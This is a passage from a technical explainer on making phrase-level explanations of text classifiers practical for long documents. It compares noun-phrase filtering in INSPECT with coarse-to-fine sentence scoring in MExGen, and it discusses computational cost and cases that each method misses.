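A parser builds a separate tree for each sentence. A 6,200-word scientific paper with 25 words per sentence has about 250 trees and up to 12,150 candidate phrases. If each classifier run takes a hundredth of a second, scoring each phrase alone takes about two minutes. Sampling and Occlusion takes over 80 minutes because it uses 40 runs per phrase.

INSPECT, a 2022 system by Joshi and colleagues, adapts SelfExplain to long documents. It finds a document's key phrases by explaining a classifier that predicts the document's topics. Joshi and colleagues judged that scoring every phrase in the parse tree would take too much computation, so they kept only noun phrases. They also split each document into overlapping blocks of 512 tokens and scored the phrases within each block, so a phrase in the introduction can't interact with one in the conclusion.

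Noun phrases work fairly well for identifying topics. INSPECT, trained on 8,317 machine-learning papers, produced phrases with an average F1 of 0.574 against phrases that people had marked in scientific abstracts. The best older method tested alongside it scored 0.480. On news articles, INSPECT only tied with the best older method. The score averages exact and partial matches and measures plausibility.

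For sentiment, keeping only noun phrases would remove much of the evidence. The only noun phrase in "The film is not very interesting" is "The film", and "It bored me" leaves only "It" and "me". Some negative phrases, such as "no plot" or "a waste of time", survive because they are noun phrases. Joshi and colleagues tested only topic labels, where losing a "not" rarely matters, since an article about a merger that didn't happen is still about business. A sentiment version could add verb and adjective phrases to the noun phrases. If that produces too many phrases, it could instead add only the smallest phrase around each negation, such as "is not very interesting" in the film sentence.

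### Starting with sentences

Instead of dropping certain kinds of phrase, a method can score sentences first and split only the important ones, as Monteiro Paes and colleagues do in MExGen (2024). For the 250-sentence paper, splitting only the top ten takes 730 runs, about 6% of the full number. It also means parsing only ten sentences, and parser errors can't affect the first stage. (Sentence boundaries can, and they are hard to find in posts without punctuation.)

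SCAR, a method for long texts, and the 2026 energy-based method explain decisions using whole sentences, not shorter phrases. This may be enough for someone checking which part of a report led to a decision, but it won't distinguish the complaint from the praise in a sentence that contains both.

Going from coarse to fine can miss important sentences at the first step. Two sentences that make the same complaint can hide each other's effect, as "dull" and "awful" did, so both may rank too low for the method to split them. Scoring each sentence alone as well would identify them, but would take another 250 runs.

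A complaint can also depend on a pair of sentences, as in "They wrote the script in a weekend. It shows." Both sentences could get high removal scores, but splitting "It shows" into "It" and "shows" doesn't explain the complaint. The method needs to be able to return the two sentences together. Adding every pair of neighboring sentences as a candidate takes only 249 more runs for the whole paper, though it won't help when the related sentences are pages apart.
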